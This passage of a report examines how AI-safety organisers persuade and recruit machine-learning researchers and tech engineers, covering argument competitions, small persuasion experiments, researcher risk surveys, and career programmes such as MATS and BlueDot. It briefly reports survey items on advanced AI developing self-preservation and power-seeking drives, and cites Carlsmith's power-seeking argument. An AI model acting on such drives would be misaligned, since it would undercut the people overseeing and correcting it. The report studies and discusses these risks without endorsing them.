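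In May 2025 Arkose asked for at least $200,000 to continue. Several funders had told it that it fell just short of their standard. It closed soon afterwards, having applied to every major funder of this kind of work and received little explanation. Arkose guessed that funders might fear a poor call would put a senior researcher off the subject. Its earlier appeal had listed other ways the project could fail. One call might not be enough to make someone change direction mid-career, and the field might be short of exceptional researchers rather than merely interested ones. Few six-month replies had been published, so funders had little evidence against either possibility.

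Gates had left to work on FAR AI's events. FAR AI's profile, *Vael Gates*, lists Gates as the current head of content at another organisation, Humans in Control.

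## Tests of which readings and arguments persuade technical staff

In the spring of 2022, soon after Gates finished the interviews, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. The organisers asked for paragraphs, or one-liners of 25 words or fewer, to use with policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. They expected executives to read the arguments with funding and hiring decisions in mind. They thought researchers might have heard of existential risk but not felt they had to act on it.

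One entry for executives and policymakers was the question of why anyone would build an AI that did not share their values, when nobody would hire an employee without references. Another was for cryptocurrency researchers who ask why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI. The suggested reply was to ask them why people can't switch off bitcoin.

The organisers said they would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness, and would reject misleading ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, they received more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers helped choose the best, and staff then reviewed and fact-checked them before releasing about the top tenth of entries. The organisers had planned to test arguments on each audience after the competition closed, but they mentioned no such test when they announced the results. When a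 reader asked for a ranking by effectiveness, they replied that they did not have enough data to rank the 80 or so winners. The winning arguments were therefore the ones that seemed effective to volunteers and staff, who presumably already took the subject seriously.

### Eight readings and 28 researchers

In a 2022 pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, tested longer material on its intended audience. They asked randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences of the previous year to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Most items had 28 raters, and the rest had 29 or 30.

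Most of the introductions were by machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts, "More Is Different for AI", discuss how systems behave in new ways as they get larger. Samuel Bowman urged language researchers to engage with safety, John Schulman answered common arguments about alignment, Stuart Russell summarised the main worry, and Paul Christiano surveyed current research. Gates contributed a talk about the interviews. The other two were an essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on why alignment could be hard, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on his argument about power-seeking AI.

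| Question | Order of ratings, highest first |
|---|---|
| How much did you like it? | Steinhardt; Gates; Schulman, Russell and Bowman; Christiano and Cotra; Carlsmith |
| How far do you agree with it? | Steinhardt; Bowman, Schulman, Gates and Russell; Cotra and Carlsmith |
| How informative was it? | Steinhardt; Gates; Bowman; Cotra, Christiano, Schulman and Russell; Carlsmith |

Names without a semicolon between them had similar ratings. Gates and Burns did not rank Christiano on agreement. Readers agreed with Cotra less than with Schulman or Russell but found her about as informative.

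In written comments, readers repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and asked for writing that was "realistic" and not "speculative". Gates and Burns had the impression that effective altruists thought highly of the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, so organisers who sent researchers their own favourites may have been choosing badly. Gates and Burns recommended more short technical primers and lists of problems researchers could start on immediately.

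Hobbhahn had reached a similar view from conversations, which makes the general pattern more believable. But eight items are too few to show why researchers preferred some over others. The technical ones also tended to make milder claims and to have authors who were better known in the field, and any of these differences could explain the ratings.

### Why a popular text may not persuade

Gates and Burns did not ask whether anything had changed a reader's mind. Suppose one researcher rates Steinhardt's posts 6 out of 7 and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent both before and after reading them. Another finds Carlsmith's talk irritating and rates it 3, but moves from 1 per cent to 4. Steinhardt's posts would have the higher rating even though only Carlsmith's talk had persuaded anyone.

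One commenter on the results noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with all of them and carry on as before. Another thought that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. A third replied that an uncontroversial text may start people thinking about the subject and make them more receptive months later. This is possible, but nobody followed up with the readers to find out.

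Gates's talk is the more encouraging result for organisers. It did well on all three questions even though Gates spent 48 minutes on alignment and existential risk, so researchers do not dislike all material that deals with the subject directly. But the talk had an unusual advantage, because it was about what other conference authors had said in the interviews, including their objections.

The author's standing may have mattered as much as the content. A researcher may call a claim insightful when it comes from a respected colleague and speculative when it comes from a stranger. Another commenter proposed separating the two effects by giving people the same texts with the authors' names swapped, though the researchers would need to be told about the deception afterwards. Gates agreed that status was important but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers for such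 a test. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, and the participants were still waiting for Gates to pay them, but Gates thought this made little difference because they criticised the talk freely.

Everyone also received the items in a specified order. Someone whose first reading on the subject is Carlsmith may judge the next text differently from someone who has just read Steinhardt, and some readers were probably bored by the eighth introduction. Shuffling the order for each person would have been easy and would have spread these effects evenly across the texts.

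### Severin Field's experiment

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Severin Field, a research fellow on an AI safety programme in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage, then rated the statements again. Field based the statements on objections that the language model Claude had extracted from 42 of Gates's interviews.

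Survey software assigned each person one of four passages at random:

- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates and Burns had also used.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies.
- "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future.
- A WIRED news article about preventing malicious uses of AI. It does not mention human-level AI or existential risk, and served as the baseline.

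Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small and uncertain to show that any passage had an effect. They rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Some of their complaints resembled those Gates and Burns had collected. One reader objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, and another saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views and find it hard to update them, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, got past the reading to the last part of the survey. With a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference detectable between two groups of 22 is about 2.8 × √(2/22), or roughly 0.85 standard deviations. Answers to one statement, that people generally overstate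 catastrophic risks from AI, had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. One passage would therefore have had to leave its readers a full point lower than another on a five-point scale, for example by moving the average reader from neutral to "disagree", and few people change that much after reading for five minutes.

Measuring how much each person changed is more sensitive than comparing final answers, but it would still miss the modest effects that a short passage probably has. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between final answers, Field would have needed about 390 readers for each passage, which would have meant sending nearly 20,000 invitations at the same completion rate. The 24 people who dropped out are also a problem, because people annoyed by a passage may have been the most likely to stop.

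The experiment also reached few engineers at companies. Field reports that 16 per cent of respondents worked in industry. The percentages for the four occupations fit a total of 86 respondents but not 111, so probably 14 of them worked in industry. Only three or four of those would have read each passage, too few to show how company staff react to it.

### Newer experiments, mostly on the public

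More recent tests have found larger effects or covered broader audiences, but they do not show what persuades technical staff. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to home, such as losing work or damage to mental health. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles. One group's packet, called "Doomsday", focused on severe risks to society. The researchers included it to check whether a single sitting could shift people's views at all. Engineers who build these systems may react quite differently to the same articles.

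Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded, they gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it.

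People who already knew the arguments moved less:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The result in the last row comes from two people lowering their estimates, and "expert" here means someone who claimed to know the arguments very well, not someone who builds AI. Still, most staff at frontier AI companies have already heard the arguments, so if the pattern holds for them, another talk will change few minds.

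The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the talk, when people might feel pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-authored the study. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of those in the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The gap between newcomers and people who knew the subject is harder to attribute to these problems, because everyone heard the same talk, although newcomers may feel more pressure to defer to a speaker.

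Field's experiment is still the closest published one to a test on technical staff, and nobody appears to have published one on employees of frontier AI companies. In 2026, organisers choosing what to send an engineer still rely mainly on ratings that 28 people gave in 2022.

### Are researchers unconcerned because they are unfamiliar?

Field argues that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, organisers could persuade many researchers simply by explaining the basic ideas.

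Most respondents did not know the field's vocabulary. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or knew "a fair amount" about it. Another 16 per cent knew a little, and the remaining 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and more if anyone chose "heard of it". Alignment itself was much more familiar, with 47 per cent knowing it well or knowing a fair amount about it.

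People who knew AI-safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

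Cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. Safety researchers, for example, know the terms because of their work and are very concerned. They made up 9 per cent of the sample and came mostly from Field's own fellowship programme. On the five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, against 3.57 in industry. Leaving them out might weaken the correlation considerably.

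People can also accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of Field's respondents, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them hardly knew the phrase. Teaching them the vocabulary would add little to their agreement.

The Harvard audience offers some evidence against Field's view. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their estimates of the risk. However, selection could have hidden a link, because people who knew little and did not care had no reason to come. A direct test would be to give half of a group of researchers a neutral explanation of instrumental convergence and the other half an explanation of an unrelated idea, then compare their beliefs about risk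 some weeks later.

### What researchers believe already

Two large surveys give a better idea of what technical readers already believe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more.

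O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. When asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, about 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7) were all more common answers. Most of the researchers (87 per cent) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

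These findings are compatible, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. But the two teams prefer different kinds of question. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. They also note that AI Impacts, which ran the other survey, focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarmism.

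AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of the four versions and 10 per cent for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question created the result, but it does not rule out that worried people were more willing to take part. Asking people for a single worry has a different weakness, because it does not show how seriously they take their second or third.

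Company researchers seem to start with much the same views as academics. Karanam, who sorted most of the written answers for O'Donovan's team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure was consistent between universities and industry. However, people at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4). They may therefore be more resistant to an alarming message, even if they share some of the fear.

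Many researchers also accept part of what an introductory reading argues. Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's warning that a highly capable system would carry out people's literal requests and miss what they wanted, and 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Seventy per cent wanted society to give safety research more priority. Yet respondents did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. The 97 interviews had shown a similar gap between accepting the argument and wanting to work on the problem. A recruiter might do better with a text about why the work is urgent and what a newcomer could achieve than with another argument that the problem exists.

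The survey may also help explain Carlsmith's low ratings. Respondents considered eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait. Researchers may have disliked the talk because they disagreed with it, and if so, a more technical version would not help much.

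Organisers are poorly placed to guess what this audience will find reasonable. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field who were due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is five times the researchers' figure, although the questions and dates differ. The researchers may also have changed their answers since 2023 and 2024, because AI has advanced a great deal.

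The wording of a question can also change people's answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when this would be true of every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Measuring the effect of a reading therefore requires asking identical questions before and after it, as Field did.

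### Choosing arguments for effect or for truth

The 2022 competition started a dispute on LessWrong about whether organisers should seek persuasive arguments at all. One commenter called the project "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for arguments chosen to convince, on only one side, and asked for one-liners. He accepted that it might still be worth doing, but thought a community that values truth should make people somewhat uncomfortable about it. The forum's moderators took the announcement off the front page, where posts are supposed to explain rather than persuade.

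The organisers pointed to their rule against misleading entries. Some supporters went further and argued that if AI threatened everyone's life and careful reasoning had failed to persuade people, refusing to study persuasion would be self-indulgent. Another said that every political movement tests its slogans, and a critic replied that the same excuse would cover anything movements do.

Fact-checking removes false statements, but it doesn't correct for selection. Suppose one in 20 arguments for a true claim sounds strong to an engineer, but only one in 100 for a false claim. If an engineer hears one argument picked at random and it seems strong, that is some evidence for the claim, because this is five times as likely if the claim is true. If organisers instead collect 800 arguments and pass on the best, the engineer will almost certainly hear one that seems strong whether or not the claim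 is true, so hearing it is almost no evidence for the claim.

This problem is worst for one-liners and analogies, which give the listener little to check. By contrast, an engineer can look for a mistake in Soares's example of the broom and the cauldron, even if he discarded many other examples first. Advocates can also choose between accurate statistics that leave very different impressions. One entry for policymakers gave experts' average estimate of the chance of extinction from misaligned AI this century as 10 to 20 per cent, with a question mark after the figure. In a survey of researchers that summer, the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI was 14 per cent and the median was 5 per cent.

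Commenters suggested remedies such as giving half the money to the best arguments against worrying about AI, or paying for refutations of the winning entries. One of the organisers was open to accepting arguments on both sides, but another commenter thought it foolish to pay for the other side's rhetoric. Refutations seem the better use of the money, since they would expose weak arguments before anyone used them on an executive.

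Another suggestion was to measure understanding instead of agreement. After hearing an argument, people would answer questions as they thought someone worried about AI would, and the argument that led to the most accurate answers would be judged best. This would reward clarity, and an engineer who understood the argument but rejected it would still count as a success. Recruiters could not use the test to predict who was likely to change jobs, but it would help show whether those who did had understood what they were agreeing to.

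In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety offered another $20,000, this time for "explainers" that drew on several sources and that newcomers could follow. As before, it invited summaries making the case for AI safety and refused to reward anything it believed false or misleading. It also advised people who wanted to use the winning arguments in public to contact it first and to know their audience.

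## Moving engineers from large technology companies into safety jobs

An engineer at Google, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft who accepts the argument for AI risk still has to find a safety job. They may first need to learn a new subject, show that they can do the work, and live on much less money for some months. Four nonprofits help with different parts of this. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, lists vacancies and suggests candidates to employers. BlueDot Impact runs courses and makes grants. MATS runs a research fellowship, and High Impact Professionals coaches people in mid-career.

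### One engineer's route

Ruth, an invented example, has built storage systems at Amazon for eight years. She first comes across AI risk in a video. 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel on the subject in July 2025, and its first long video had more than three million views within a month. The organisation had also spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on online adverts and sponsored videos, but it cut this spending after finding that they brought in too few of its most promising users to justify the cost.

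Next Ruth takes one of BlueDot's free online courses, which require 25 to 40 hours and can fit around a job. According to BlueDot's *About us*, the courses had 3,500 participants in 2024 and have had more than 10,000 since 2022. BlueDot advertises that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". That rate depends on which roles BlueDot counts as impactful and which graduates it can trace, and some graduates were presumably already looking for such jobs when they enrolled.

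Ruth then applies to 80,000 Hours for a call with an adviser. In 2024 the organisation received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. Each adviser speaks to 10 to 12 people a week, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, and has to judge during the call which introduction or objection is most likely to change what the person does next.

If 80,000 Hours turns her down, Ruth could try High Impact Professionals, which runs a free six-week programme for experienced people sympathetic to effective altruism. The organisation's *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 79 of the 359 people (22 per cent) in the programme's first seven rounds had moved into "high-impact careers" by May 2026. This is not a rate for AI safety, because an earlier notice from the organisation lists GiveWell and the Malaria Consortium among the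 new employers. For 2025, High Impact Professionals counted more than 50 career moves across all its activities. It also removed a few earlier moves from its records because they had never happened.

Ruth now needs some work to show an employer. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 awards that average about $3,200, enough for a modest project in her evenings. In summer 2026 the MATS fellowship offered 12 weeks of research with a mentor, in Berkeley, in London or remotely, plus a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Unless Amazon gives her leave, though, Ruth has to resign to do it.

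Ruth could also resign and use a grant to replace part of her lost pay. BlueDot offers *Career Transition Grants* of between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who will work full-time on the move. It has made 84 grants, averaging about $63,000, which is probably well below a year's pay for someone with her experience. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants have already started, asks for weekly updates, and takes back any unspent money if they find a full-time job. Applicants don't have to show that they couldn't move without the grant. It may only let them start sooner or try something more ambitious, so the number of recipients overstates how many people moved because of the money.

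Finally, Ruth looks for a job. The 80,000 Hours job board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, and the organisation knows of 142 people who found a position through the board that year, counting some volunteer work and grants. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports about 181 further placements, found in a later survey of 91 employers. The organisation's headhunters might also suggest Ruth to an employer. According to De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, they ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026 and have helped place more than 40 people since 2025. Some of these routes lead to jobs at frontier AI companies, which other AI-risk organisations would prefer she did not take.

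### Andy Jones's appeal in 2021

Many engineers never try to move into safety work because they assume they are not qualified. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, tried to correct this assumption in "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers", posted on LessWrong in November 2021. He told readers that if they thought they could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to a shared program, which its maintainers check before accepting) for a major machine-learning library, leading safety laboratories wanted to interview them straight away. He wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work and that other organisations had told him the same.

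Engineers who knew the field from MIRI's mathematics might have thought it had no use for them. Jones gave them a test of ordinary professional skill that they could apply to themselves in a few minutes. He also offered an interview with an employer that had vacancies. He had less need to reassure readers about pay, since Anthropic was already well funded. But an interview does not guarantee an offer, and each applicant may spend weeks preparing. The employer benefits from a larger pool of applicants even if it rejects nearly all of them.

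Later evidence on whether programming skill is the right test is mixed. MATS (2026) analysed a coding test it gave to applicants in three cohorts. When one admitted and one rejected applicant were compared at random, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. This suggests that beyond a certain level of programming skill, other abilities matter more. It does not mean that weak programmers would have done just as well, because few were admitted.

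A well-known employer on a CV may also help less than engineers expect. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds the movement's online forum, had 85 applicants for a software engineering job. It found that candidates with long experience, some of it at prestigious companies, often failed, and that conventional qualifications hardly predicted who got an offer. This was one small hiring round for a web developer, so it is weak evidence about research posts.

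### Jen Baik's appeal in 2026

Meta laid off staff on 20 May 2026 (HRKatha, 2026). Two days later Jen Baik, who had left Google the year before, published *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* on LinkedIn, asking people who had lost their jobs to include AI safety in their job search.

Baik's readers had already lost their salaries, so she did not have to persuade them to give one up. She suggested four steps: learn the basics, work out which role might fit, apply for safety jobs alongside other jobs, and look into grants and fellowships if an application goes well. The third step addresses the fear of a dead end, since a few extra applications take little effort and leave other options open. She told readers that five to ten years in technology qualified them for much of what the field needs, and she described the jobs as well paid.

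Baik supported this with four examples, all from companies her readers would respect:

| Person | Old job | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Software engineer, Amazon | BlueDot's incubator, then technical staff at Andon Labs |
| Caleb | Software engineer, Google | Research fellow alongside Redwood Research |
| Scott | Principal product manager, Amazon | A start-up accelerator, then founder of Luthien Research |
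| Baik herself | Product operations, Google | Community organiser, next job undecided |

These examples are probably most reassuring about status, because a laid-off engineer can see former peers with recognisable new titles. They are less reassuring about finding a job. Baik wrote that most people who had made the move had no grand plan, and that after a few applications and conversations they found the field "more open than they expected". But by her account, none of the four simply applied for an advertised post and got it. Jack and Scott went through programmes for founders, Caleb had a fellowship, and Baik did not yet know what she would do next.

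Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged some of her claims. She had written that the whole field had "a measly $50 million". One commenter answered that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone had granted $140 million in 2025, and that total spending might exceed $1 billion. Another, whose organisation had just finished a hiring round, said it had turned down people with exceptional talent and persistence. He suggested that newcomers start as volunteers, which is hard to do for someone who has just lost their income.

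Baik published her results, which few organisers do in such detail. According to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, her appeal was shown 118,000 times in 12 days, helped by advertising paid for with a small BlueDot grant. About 2,200 people opened the article and 27 booked a call, but only about 11 calls had taken place when she stopped counting. She considered two of the callers promising enough for monthly check-ins. By July, one person had a place on a security residency and another had reached the late interviews for an operations job. BlueDot had also received at least five course applications that mentioned her. She did not report anyone starting a safety job, though two months is a short time to change careers.

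She had expected callers who already accepted the argument and wanted to know where to apply, but many needed an introduction to the subject. People who had worked in trust and safety, the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms, often took AI safety to mean much the same thing. Her list of resources overwhelmed an experienced engineer during a call. She also found no guide that matches technology job titles to their equivalents in safety.

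Jones wrote for a narrow group and gave them a single test, while Baik invited almost anyone who had worked in technology. Baik reached people Jones would have missed, but she had to sort through them herself. She concluded that she should have required people to fill in a form before booking a call.

### From MATS applicants to extra researchers

MATS publishes unusually complete figures, so they are the best for estimating what such a programme adds. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 fellowship, for which 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Language-model scores for research, technical and other skills reduced these to 804. Mentors then ranked 189 people, and MATS offered places to 126 of them, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants.

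MATS usually takes about 120 fellows at a time, and says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. To estimate how many fellows in a new cohort will enter safety work because of MATS, one can apply that rate and subtract those who would have found such work anyway. Nobody has measured that share, so the table uses a range of 30 to 70 per cent.

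| Step | People | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | Count |
| Received an offer | 126 | Count |
| Took a place | About 120 | Usual size of a cohort |
| Later work in safety | About 96 | 80 per cent, borrowed from earlier cohorts |
| Would have done so anyway | 36 to 84 | Guess |
| Extra people in safety | 12 to 60 | Depends on the guess |

The answer varies fivefold depending on the share of people who would have moved anyway, which nobody knows. There are reasons to think it is high. About a quarter of the 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. People that persistent tend to find another way into the field. Applicants also did better in selection if they had a reference from an AI safety organisation, which means some already had contacts in the field.

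In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, 32 alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. But MATS warns that alumni chose whether to answer, that successful ones were more likely to do so, and that their opinions are not a controlled estimate of the programme's effect.

The programme could replace much of the guesswork by following up the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who went on the waiting list, since they are the rejected applicants most like the fellows. If, two years later, 80 per cent of the 126 people with offers were in safety work, against 60 per cent of the 63, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 34. The gap would probably still overstate MATS's effect, because some of it would reflect differences that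 had led mentors to rank the waiting list lower, but it would be far better evidence than a survey of alumni.

Even a good estimate would not show how many engineers MATS moves out of large technology companies, because its fellows also include students and academics. It would also leave out the effect on other applicants. If safety organisations have a fixed number of vacancies, a fellow who gets one displaces another applicant, so the employer may get a better researcher but the field does not grow.

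### Too few people or too few jobs?

Organisations that train newcomers often say the field is short of talent. MATS calls reducing AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges", yet it rejects about 94 per cent of its applicants. Some of them might have done as well as those it accepts, since application data explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

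BlueDot wrote in an account of its first week-long incubator for founders that more talented people were interested in AI safety than existing organisations could absorb. But *The Bridge*, BlueDot's plan for its larger grants, says the biggest bottleneck is getting the right people to commit fully. Both can be true if the field has many interested beginners but few experienced people who can lead a project without much supervision.

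In mid-2025, the headhunters at 80,000 Hours thought they were held back mainly by the number of worthwhile jobs. By August 2026, De Santis named the quality and breadth of their candidate database as the biggest constraint, because about half the people whom employers eventually hired had never been in it. Employers had still found someone to hire in those cases, so the headhunters lacked knowledge of who was available rather than a supply of suitable people. Demand for their searches had meanwhile grown, which suggests that jobs were becoming less scarce.

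The shortage also depends on the type of work. BlueDot's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* cites two analyses that found dozens of qualified applicants for research posts but often only a few for posts such as programme manager or chief of staff. Baik likewise told callers that research was competitive and that organisations badly needed people for everything else. Ang (2026), in *What even is a generalist?*, agrees that the field needs a wider range of talent but questions whether "generalist" is a useful name for it. Engineers would struggle to prepare for a job that has no agreed description. Experience managing a team at Amazon might improve Ruth's chances more than slightly better programming skills would, though she may not want to give up technical work.

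Supervision may be the hardest limit to remove. MATS has about 100 mentors for each cohort of 120 fellows. BlueDot's *Startup studio* sets a goal of 100,000 people in full-time AI safety work by 2030. In October 2026, BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, put the number at two or three thousand. Starting from 3,000, the field would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year for four years. If everyone in it trained one newcomer a year, it would double each year and reach only 48,000.

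BlueDot's answer is to help people start new organisations. It invites potential founders to San Francisco for a week, with all expenses paid and up to $200,000 in funding, and advises newcomers to begin with a problem they want to solve instead of looking at which jobs are open. This could create the missing jobs, but starting an organisation is a lot to ask of engineers who have only worked for large companies. Many people who are good at running storage systems would be bad at raising money or choosing a research agenda. Despite her appeal, Baik wrote in another post that telling everyone to change career makes little sense, "especially if there is not a role for them to land". An engineer with a mortgage therefore has good reason to keep their job until another employer makes an offer.

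### How the field recruits and forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied this recruitment from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the habits a group uses to decide what counts as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety drew several communities together, and examine four activities that develop and spread their ideas: career advice and online forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their central claim is that the field's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer learns from the same community what the problem is, how urgent it is, which research counts and where to work.

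Ruth's route fits this description fairly well. 80,000 Hours made the video, advised her, advertised the vacancies and could recommend her to an employer. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot, High Impact Professionals and Baik's organising work in San Francisco. Baik's experience with callers also supports the paper. She found it hard to convince people as fully as employers might want unless they already thought like effective altruists or gave great weight to the distant future. If employers choose people partly for their conviction, agreement within the field is weaker evidence that its beliefs are correct.

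In a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the hosts summarise her view more sharply, saying that a spiral of urgency, which the community keeps reproducing, sustains the field. This is harder to accept as a full explanation. The worry is older than the institutions that now spread it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which takes up the paper's account of the field's culture, also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about "the dominance of the machine". Some people who share the worry also come from outside this community. Many of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave the risk some weight, and most of them had presumably never had a career call or entered a prize competition.

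Another reply is that every profession trains newcomers in its own assumptions, and that a belief can be true however people came to hold it. Oncologists, for example, learn from other oncologists which problems matter, but they can check many of their beliefs against what happens to patients. Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction that way. Transformer argues that by separating from universities, safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Outside reviewers are one of those strengths, and they matter more when colleagues have all come through the same few programmes.

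Employers could also rely less on belief as a qualification. Baik thought belief mattered most in research, then in policy and programme management, and least in operations and systems. She asked whether a highly skilled person who cares about the subject in a general way must accept the whole argument about global catastrophe to work in the field. A safety organisation that needs someone to run its computing cluster could hire Ruth even if she doubted that argument, and she would have less reason to agree with everyone else.

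## Raising money from technology employees

Engineers who stay at a technology company can still donate part of their pay. Organisers courted Thiel, Tallinn and Musk individually, but a large company employs thousands of potential donors and often adds to what they give. For years these gifts were fairly small, and most of the money organisers could trace went to global health. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gave its staff far more to donate, although most of them cannot give it away before the spring of 2027.

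### Talks and giving drives

Employees who support effective altruism have set up groups at companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. According to *Promote EA in your workplace*, a page of advice from the movement, they usually run discussion groups for curious colleagues and hold donation drives that use the employer's matching scheme, often in the holiday season. Microsoft's group began as a Facebook group to which its founder added employees more or less at random.

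Microsoft also holds an annual campaign called Give Month, when it urges staff to attend charity events. In 2020 the group brought in One for the World, a nonprofit that asks people for regular gifts to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *How we promoted EA at a large tech company (v2.0)* (Lewars, 2021) reports that after a few presentations, 13 people (22 per cent) started regular donations worth over $38,000 a year in total, or about $2,900 each, and 25 people gave at least once.

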